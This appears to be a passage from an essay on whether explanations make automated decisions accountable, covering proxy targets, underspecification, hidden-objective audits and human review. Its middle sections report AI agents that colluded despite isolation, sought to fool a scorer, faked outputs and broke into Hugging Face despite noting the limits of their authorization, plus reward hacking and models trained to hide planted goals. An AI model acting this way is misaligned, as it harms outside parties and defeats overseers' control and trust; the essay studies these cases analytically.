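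## Do explanations reveal a wrong or unfinished objective?

The refused applicant may have a good complaint even if her file is accurate and the program handled it as its builders intended, because the lender may have given the program the wrong goal or never settled on one. The Harvard working group recommended explanation for such cases too. If her file listed a stranger's debt, she could check it against her bank statements, but there may be no document that states what the lender wanted.

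An objective can be incomplete in three ways:

- The lender can't measure what it cares about, so it trains the model on a proxy target, such as whether a borrower falls behind in the first year.
- The lender has several aims, and nobody has decided how much of one it should give up for another.
- The lender did not foresee some cases or constraints, so neither the training data nor the instructions cover them.

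In all three situations, and whether the lender wanted repayment, profit or fair access, the refusal letter might contain the same sentence: "One missed payment lowered your score by 20 points." The objective shaped the model during training but is not one of its inputs, so a reader has to infer it from its effects on the model.

### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes of extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white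 patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. Its makers trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. A model that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill black patients were.

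Suppose a doctor has two patients with diabetes and heart failure, but one has seen few specialists because the nearest clinic is two bus rides away. A feature attribution might show that her low number of specialist visits reduced her score. The doctor would probably find this reasonable, since healthy people also see few specialists. The attribution would be faithful to the model, and the doctor would feel reassured about a score that was too low. The doctor would see the problem only if he or she already suspected that the software was predicting spending.

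Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw by comparing the scores with data on patients' actual health, separately for black and white patients. They had to choose the right outcome, because the scores predicted costs, the software's own target, about equally well for both groups. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong.

This partly answers the working group's objection that statistics work badly when nobody can fully formalise the objective, because detecting a bad proxy is much easier than defining the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete definition of medical need, but they had a second rough measure, the number of chronic illnesses, which disagreed with the first in a way that was hard to excuse.

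Once they knew what the software predicted, they could see why the scores were biased. Defenders of explanation could fairly count this as an explanation, and a doctor would have found it very useful to read "This score predicts how much you will cost." But that sentence describes how the makers trained the software, which is the kind of fact Selbst and Barocas want companies to put in their design records. It would be hard to work out from an analysis of one patient's score.

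The study's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that gave healthier white patients' places to sicker black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained models on different targets. The top group was 14.1% black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Equalising illness at the cut-off and replacing the target are both reasonable ways to fix the flaw, but they select very different groups of patients. The data showed that cost was a bad target, but people still had to decide what should replace it.

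The evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. That article also suggests that clinicians may not have known that a black patient's low score could reflect years of poor treatment. However, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) argues that a mismatch between the target and the real aim is common in software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future. It adds that even a good prediction doesn't tell an organisation whom to help. For example, a hospital may correctly predict that a dying patient's care will be expensive, although extra appointments would do little for him.

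*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) draws on validity theory, which social scientists use to ask whether a test measures what people think it measures. The paper turns the theory into questions that an organisation can discuss when deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all. If the hospital had asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness, it might have found the flaw before there was a model to explain.

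### Several aims and no agreed weights

In the lender's formula, one missed payment cancels out 40 thousand of income. Anyone can work out this exchange rate, and some people might think it absurd, but it compares two facts about the applicant and doesn't show how the lender weighs its own aims against each other. A lender that cared only about repayment might have chosen to deduct 20 points for a missed payment. A committee might have chosen the same number because it was halfway between the 35 one manager wanted and the 5 another wanted.

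The conflict between the aims becomes clear when the lender weighs the consequences of a change. If it considered cutting the deduction to 5 points, its managers could agree on how many more people would get loans, how many of them would repay and how many would pay late fees, and still disagree about whether to make the cut.

An explanation could help indirectly by prompting questions about the objective. An ombudsman who reads that a missed payment lowers a score by 20 points may ask the managers why the deduction is that large. If one talks about defaults and another about late fees, their answers show that they disagree about what the score is for. She might have learned this without the explanation by asking them about the score's purpose directly.

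Collecting more opinions cannot by itself settle which values to pursue. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recalls a basic result in economics, that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' own assessments of how well off they are. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about those values.

They also describe a problem for organisations that can measure one aim better than another. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary and give up some of its influence over test scores. By the same reasoning, a lender that can measure defaults precisely but fair access only roughly might choose to train its model to focus less on defaults. An auditor who saw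 from an explanation that the model gave little weight to a fact that predicts default might then mistake a deliberate compromise for an error.

### Cases nobody thought of

Suppose the lender trains two models on the records of people with steady jobs. Model A uses an applicant's total pay over the past year, while model B multiplies last month's pay by 12. For steady workers the two figures are the same, so the models make the same predictions and the lender has no reason to prefer either. A steady worker who earns 36 thousand would get the same explanation from both models, that her income added 18 points.

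Then a factory closes for a month without pay. One of its workers normally earns 36 thousand and has never missed a payment. Model A counts his income as 33 thousand, gives him a score of 56.5 and approves him. Model B counts his income as zero, gives him a score of 40 and refuses him.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the usual source but behave differently on other data. In one experiment, they trained models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting points. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from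 the training data. Rudin and her colleagues welcome having many equally good models because one of them may be readable, but D'Amour and colleagues see a danger in it, because an engineer who picks one doesn't know how it will behave on other kinds of data. They recommend stress tests, which check a model on cases chosen to show whether it meets a particular requirement.

Explanations help more here than they do with competing aims. A person who reads that model B multiplies last month's pay by 12 can think of situations that are missing from past records, and that statistics computed from those records therefore can't reveal. But a letter that says only "your income added 18 points" isn't detailed enough to show how the models differ. The reader also has to think of a situation that matters, such as a factory closure, parental leave or a strike. She can then make up an applicant in that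 situation, run both models and compare the results.

### Terms that a court would read into the contract

Lawyers have long dealt with contracts that don't cover every situation, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to such a contract. Many systems learn from a reward function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to collect points by driving in circles without finishing the race. Economists would recognise this problem from employment, where workers often do what they are paid for rather than what their employer wants.

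A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars gave up on writing such contracts decades ago. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons, most of which also apply to AI developers. The table applies these reasons to the lender.

| Why contracts have gaps | How the lender's objective might get the same gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | No one considered a month without pay |
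| Working out every term would cost too much | Staff didn't study rare kinds of applicant |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | Nobody can tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The lender plans to retrain the model next year |
| The parties expect a judge to fill the gap | The lender waits for a regulator to define fair access |
| One side gains by keeping quiet | A manager doesn't mention how much the late fees bring in |

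The last two rows matter for accountability because a lender may leave its goal vague on purpose, and it then has little reason to produce an explanation that reveals the gap.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the written words alone. A robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room will knock over a vase later placed in its path, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A worker who is paid per box, and whose contract also never mentions vases, will walk round it. She knows that a court might charge her for the breakage, that her employer might not hire her again, and that she would feel bad about it. Lawyers call these unwritten obligations implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human goals will have to draw on the same outside rules and customs.

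They consider writing those customs into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will make them sicker. Then they may care about it more than anything else. The machine would need a way to find out what the people around it would expect. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous for anyone to list, let alone score.

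Suppose the worker breaks the vase and tells the judge, "My contract pays me only for boxes." That explanation may be completely faithful, and it shows the judge exactly where the contract has a gap, but it doesn't supply the missing term. To fill the gap, the judge will ask what a reasonable person would have understood the job to include.

An ombudsman could treat the lender in the same way. She might hold that a model that selects people because they are likely to pay late fees breaches the lender's implied duty to consider each application on its merits. Outside norms help less if the managers are choosing between lawful aims. Almost everybody agrees about vases, but a community may be as divided as the managers over whether a lender should put repayment before access. Somebody with authority, perhaps a legislature, would then have to choose.

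### Looking for an objective that somebody has hidden

A company might also know its system's objective and conceal it, or a system might learn a goal that its developers never intended. Researchers have begun to test whether auditors could discover such objectives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a contest that Marks and colleagues ran that year. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. For instance, the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the language model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The team also trained the language model not to reveal what it was doing.

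Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them identified it. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model and had no access to the training data or the model's internals, so we can't tell from the contest how much each limitation mattered. An applicant or a claimant's lawyer would normally have the same limited access as the fourth team.

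A single model allows only limited conclusions, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers taught some models the behaviour with example conversations and others with invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. A program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

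| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
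| A second AI that gives the model many passages of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work by trying many different prompts and examining the responses. Tools that read or alter the model's internals come closer to explaining it, but they helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

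Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or had the right clue but failed to draw the right conclusion. People who receive a list of feature attributions face similar difficulties. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so a more capable one might do better.

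What an audit finds depends heavily on which situations the auditor examines. With the standard test conversations, the investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without them. The standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage and were not designed to cover every behaviour that might matter. An audit for hidden goals, like a stress test, therefore depends on someone thinking of the right situation to test.

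These studies are more informative about wrong objectives than about unfinished ones. The researchers had planted a definite goal in each model, so they could check whether the guesses were right. For the lender whose managers disagree about the objective, there is no correct answer to check against. A perfect audit of its model might establish that it predicts default, but the managers would still have to decide whether default is what it should predict.

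### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later read the agents' reasoning in unusual detail, which makes the break-in the best recent case for studying what an explanation can reveal about an AI system's goals.

OpenAI had set the agents a series of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. As the broadcaster KQED sums up the gap in the instructions, OpenAI told the agents to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or attack another company. According to OpenAI's early account, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers.

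METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of the main motive. For this investigation, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Some of the exercises were impossible because of errors in the test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the exercise. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the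 agents would have passed if they had handed in the proof.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 of the agents gave for joining. The reasons included learning about the scorer or getting access to it for 97 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for 89, so OpenAI's early account had some basis. When the investigators asked for each agent's primary motive, it was understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

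To prevent a repeat, OpenAI should guard the answers better if the agents were mainly trying to get them. If the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, it might help more to remove the impossible exercises and tell agents plainly how OpenAI will score them. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), another cause was that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

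The agents' reasoning also revealed a conflict of aims. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but very rarely stopped. This complicates the lesson of the vase, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worried about a machine that can't tell what its instructions leave unsaid, and these agents could tell but went ahead anyway. Implied terms restrain people partly because people expect to suffer for ignoring them. The agents took great care to avoid a penalty from a scorer that didn't exist, but seemed to expect none for breaking into another company.

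The explanation has weaknesses as evidence. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, as the experiments with planted hints showed. The obvious test would be to rerun the exercises after telling the agents that nobody will check how they got the proof, and see whether they still attack outside systems. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked outputs, although the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests.

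However, the account also rests on what the agents did, not only on what they wrote about their motives. Many set traps to discover how the scorer ran, and some gave up their own chance of passing to do it. This behaviour would be hard to explain if they had only wanted the answers.

METR could describe what the agents were trying to achieve, but not why they came to pursue it. The terms agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had already called for independent inquiries into such incidents that would trace agents' motives back to their training. Such an inquiry would explain the objective itself, which an explanation of a single decision does not do.

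### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's conduct rather than the agents' motives. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

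California wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

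If the case depends on foreseeability, the most useful evidence will be what OpenAI knew and when. METR's timeline may therefore help the state more than METR's analysis of motives. According to the timeline, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July after replacing the system. OpenAI can answer that before restarting, it paused some tests and tried to fix the weakness. Neither side needs to know why a particular agent joined the attack, much as the diabetic patient suing under strict product liability doesn't need to know why the app chose his dose.

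The agents' reasoning could still matter when a judge decides on remedies. A judge who orders OpenAI to change its tests will want to know which changes would work, and that may depend on whether the agents were looking for solutions or trying to satisfy a scorer. But the judge won't have to weigh a passing score against Hugging Face's security, because the law against computer intrusion already settles that question. No such law settles how many defaults the lender's managers should accept for a fairer lending policy.

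### Testing for an unfinished goal

In these cases, explanations revealed a conflict between aims when someone could recognise it in ordinary language, as with the agent that had information about its limits but did not act on it. They were much less likely to reveal a bad proxy, and they did not resolve any of the conflicts. How often they would help an ordinary reviewer is less clear, because none of these studies tested reviewers on a goal that was unfinished rather than hidden.

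The AuditBench design could be adapted to test this. Researchers would build a few dozen lending models. Some would predict a poor proxy, some would compromise between two aims, some would mishandle an unusual kind of applicant, and some would have none of these faults. One group of reviewers would get explanations of 50 decisions, a second would get outcome figures for different kinds of borrowers, and a third would get the lender's design records. Each reviewer would say what each model was for and what, if anything, was wrong with it. The working group's claim would gain considerable support if the reviewers with explanations found more of the faults than the other groups without reporting faults in the sound models.

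The researchers would then ask every reviewer what the lender should do about the models with competing aims. If the reviewers who had read explanations agreed with one another noticeably more than the others did, explanations would be helping to settle such conflicts as well as expose them. If they understood the models better but were still as divided as the managers, the lender would need someone with the authority to choose.

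## Do explanations make human review better?

Courts, hospitals and lenders often have a person review a machine's output before making a decision, and many laws on automated decisions rely on that person to catch mistakes. An explanation might help the reviewer notice a mistake, but it might also persuade her to accept it. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, with tasks ranging from reading X-rays to guessing house prices.

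### Small gains on average

Explanations improve people's performance only slightly when results are pooled across experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles in which people chose between set answers. People who got a model's predictions with explanations outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who got only the predictions by 0.09, so most of the gain came from the predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of the people who got only predictions, where 50% would mean no effect.

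The gain from explanations was even smaller in studies with a low risk of bias, at 0.05, which is too small to tell apart from zero. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, though this difference could easily be chance.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of review. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90 files in 100, and a loan officer working alone is right about 80. If explanations persuade her to accept every recommendation, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she no longer catches any of the model's mistakes. A refused applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt needs her to do well on the ten files the model gets wrong.

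*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the effect of AI help separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. On 122 low-confidence items, one form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The experiment tested AI help in general, not explanations, but it shows that an average gain in accuracy can hide a large difference between the two kinds of case.

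In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and their results are more favourable to explanations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But that difference comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so people could achieve it just by agreeing with a good model. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

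### Reviewers who never learn whether they were right

People may need practice before explanations help them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked whether participants in 74 earlier experiments were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no such feedback.

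When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from 24 results and its confidence interval includes zero. None of the 74 experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast.

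If feedback is what makes explanations useful, lending is a poor setting for them. A loan officer who upholds a refusal never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If she overrules the model, she may wait a year or two to find out. When the managers disagree about what the score is for, nobody can say what the right answer was. Factual errors are easier to learn from, because someone can call the furniture shop and find out the same day whether the debt was the applicant's.

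### Doctors with a biased model

Experiments with professionals are more relevant to human review than experiments with volunteers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

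An earlier American trial tested explanations on a model that made systematic errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports that 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows the change in percentage points with it.

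| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations, which marked parts of the image, recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. This gain could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations might help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave the clinicians doing worse than with no AI.

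According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doshi-Velez and Kim relied on people to recognise a bad reason, but the clinicians mostly didn't. A marked patch on an X-ray is hard to read as a reason, though, and they might have objected to a sentence that said "I rated this patient as high risk because her bones are thin." They also saw only three cases from the biased model, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

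Some evidence points the other way. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how ordinary people understand radiology reports. Some participants who were initially wrong about cases that the AI also got wrong shifted towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake. An unconvincing explanation can therefore be useful if its flaws make someone reconsider.

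### When a readable model is too much to read

Rudin would answer the clinicians' problem with a model they could read for themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York using predictions from a simple formula. Only some participants could see the formula itself, which used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

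People who saw the two-fact formula understood it well enough to be the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have worked out why, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices nearer the American average. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one.

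Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants had too much to look at and overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a note pointing out the unusual flats, and the difference between the clear formula and the black box essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula had also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone wrote down their own price before seeing the model.

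A lender could adopt both remedies at little cost. An officer could decide on each application before she sees the score, and the software could flag a single missed payment on an otherwise clean record. But flags only catch problems that somebody anticipated, and a stranger's debt entered in the applicant's file by mistake may look ordinary. The results may also not carry over to other settings. The participants were online workers pricing flats from eight facts and their weights, and a judge with a four-line rule list has less to read. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that a reviewer who can follow a model will notice when it goes wrong.

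### When checking gets cheaper

Some psychologists treat overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, as a built-in weakness of human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people choose between checking the AI's answer and agreeing without effort, and that they check when they expect it to be worth the trouble.

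In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong advice in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder mazes, where solving the problem alone took much more work. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further. People also followed wrong advice less often when a right answer paid more.

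If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer, a reviewer has to read the passage to check the explanation, which is about as much work as answering the question herself. An explanation that saves her no effort gives her no reason to behave differently, which may account for many of the disappointing results elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to the loan files. If one file in fifty contains somebody else's debt, and checking every entry in a file takes 15 minutes, an officer must work for 12.5 hours on average to find one. If an explanation identifies the entry that decided the refusal, and checking that entry alone takes 3 minutes, she needs only 2.5 hours. An officer with a target for closed files might well skip the 15-minute check but do the 3-minute one.

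But a maze's walls are visible on the page, so anyone can check whether a proposed route goes through one. The officer can't tell a false debt from a true one on her screen, so she has to check outside the file. The three minutes are realistic only if the lender gives her a quick way to contact the shop or the applicant.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

The affected person can also start a review by appealing. Explanations may make her less likely to appeal because they tend to increase trust in the system, which is good only if the system deserves it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it.

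Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026. One group got no explanation, a second learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 in the second group and 4.33 in the third.

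The researchers take this as a sign that explanations can strengthen the legitimacy of courts, and they have a point. People who lose a fair case should be able to accept the result, and pointless appeals cost them money and delay everyone else. Whether the effect serves accountability depends on which appeals people stop making. If 1,000 people lose such cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong, it matters whether those who decide not to appeal are among the 100 or the other 900.

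| Appeals | No explanation | An explanation that only reassures | An explanation that helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the 900 correct rulings | 360 | 270 | 240 |
| Against the 100 wrong rulings | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 300 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same fall in appeals can be good or bad. The reassuring explanation leaves ten more wrong rulings in place, while the informative one leads to twenty more reaching a court that can correct them. The average intention to appeal could fall in both cases, so that fall alone can't show which has happened.

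The explanations may have discouraged appeals by reassuring people. A person who learns only how the AI works in general does not learn whether it was right in her case, yet this kind of explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific kind. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a courteous court can still rule wrongly. In Bovens's terms, a forum can only judge the cases that come before it, so a polite explanation that keeps a wrong ruling away from an appeal court weakens accountability.

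The participants had nothing at stake, and a real defendant facing prison may be much harder to reassure. Evidence on real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted case handling in the British justice system had affected the people whose cases were handled this way. Evaluations had instead asked the staff who ran the systems about time saved and satisfaction.

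### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks the law should stop relying on the reviewer in this way. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a dubious system on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the system harms somebody, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

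A loan officer who has 90 seconds for each file might confirm the refusal that was based on a stranger's debt. The lender could then tell the ombudsman that a trained employee reviewed the case. If the officer also had an explanation, the lender could add that she saw the missed payment listed and raised no objection. The explanation would make it easier to blame her, whether or not it gave her a fair chance of catching the mistake.

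Other evidence supports Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. It also cites research on Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits. Review is also harder when the system is usually right. The instructions for an exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told participants that organisations use AI only where it is very good, which makes its errors difficult to detect. If the lender's model is wrong on one file in fifty, an officer who always agrees with it is right 98% of the time.

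Before the public approves a system, Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. A common reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". On this view, giving a reviewer training, enough time and the authority to overrule the machine matters more than whether she gets a counterfactual or a list of factors.

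The experiments partly support this reply. Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation, while feedback, higher pay for correct answers and making one's own estimate first all seemed to help. But none of these experiments directly compared training or extra time with a better explanation, and none varied the reviewer's authority. The best evidence on authority is anecdotal. For example, nobody corrected Glenn Rodríguez's score, even after a staff member admitted the mistake.

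Green could accept most of this. If training and time turn out to work, an agency can show this and get approval. But he rejects letting the agency assume they work, and the experiments so far support him on that.

### Planting errors in real files

None of these experiments gave professional reviewers both false facts and an unsettled goal. Jabbour and colleagues recruited professionals, but the fault was in the model and every case had a correct diagnosis. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, identifies the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in real judicial decisions, but that trial did not test explanations of the assessments.

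A lender could run the missing experiment with its own loan officers. Researchers would insert other people's debts into some files and randomly give half the officers explanations. They would also give half of each group twice the usual time, and let some officers reverse a refusal themselves while others could only refer it to a superior. For some files, they would tell officers to pursue one goal, such as repayment. For others, they would ask officers to balance repayment and fair access without saying how. The researchers would count the planted errors that officers caught and the correct entries they questioned. On the files with two goals, they would also record whether officers reported the conflict or settled it themselves without saying so.

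If errors are rare, this experiment would need a lot of files. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors caught, the researchers would need about 350 faulty files in each group, and more if some officers are much better at catching errors than others. If one file in fifty is faulty, each group would need at least 17,500 files. The researchers could plant more errors, but officers who find a mistake every hour will look harder than officers who find one a week. Airports deal with the same difficulty by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage during ordinary shifts, to see whether screeners notice. A lender could add a few invented applications with known errors to each officer's queue every week, and after a year or so it would know how many errors its reviewers miss.

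## What courts and regulators have demanded, and what claimants obtained

A lender is unlikely to run such an experiment for one refused applicant. To get an explanation the lender would rather not give, she needs a law that entitles her to it and someone willing to enforce it. Most recent disputes have arisen under European data protection law. American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s.

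### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

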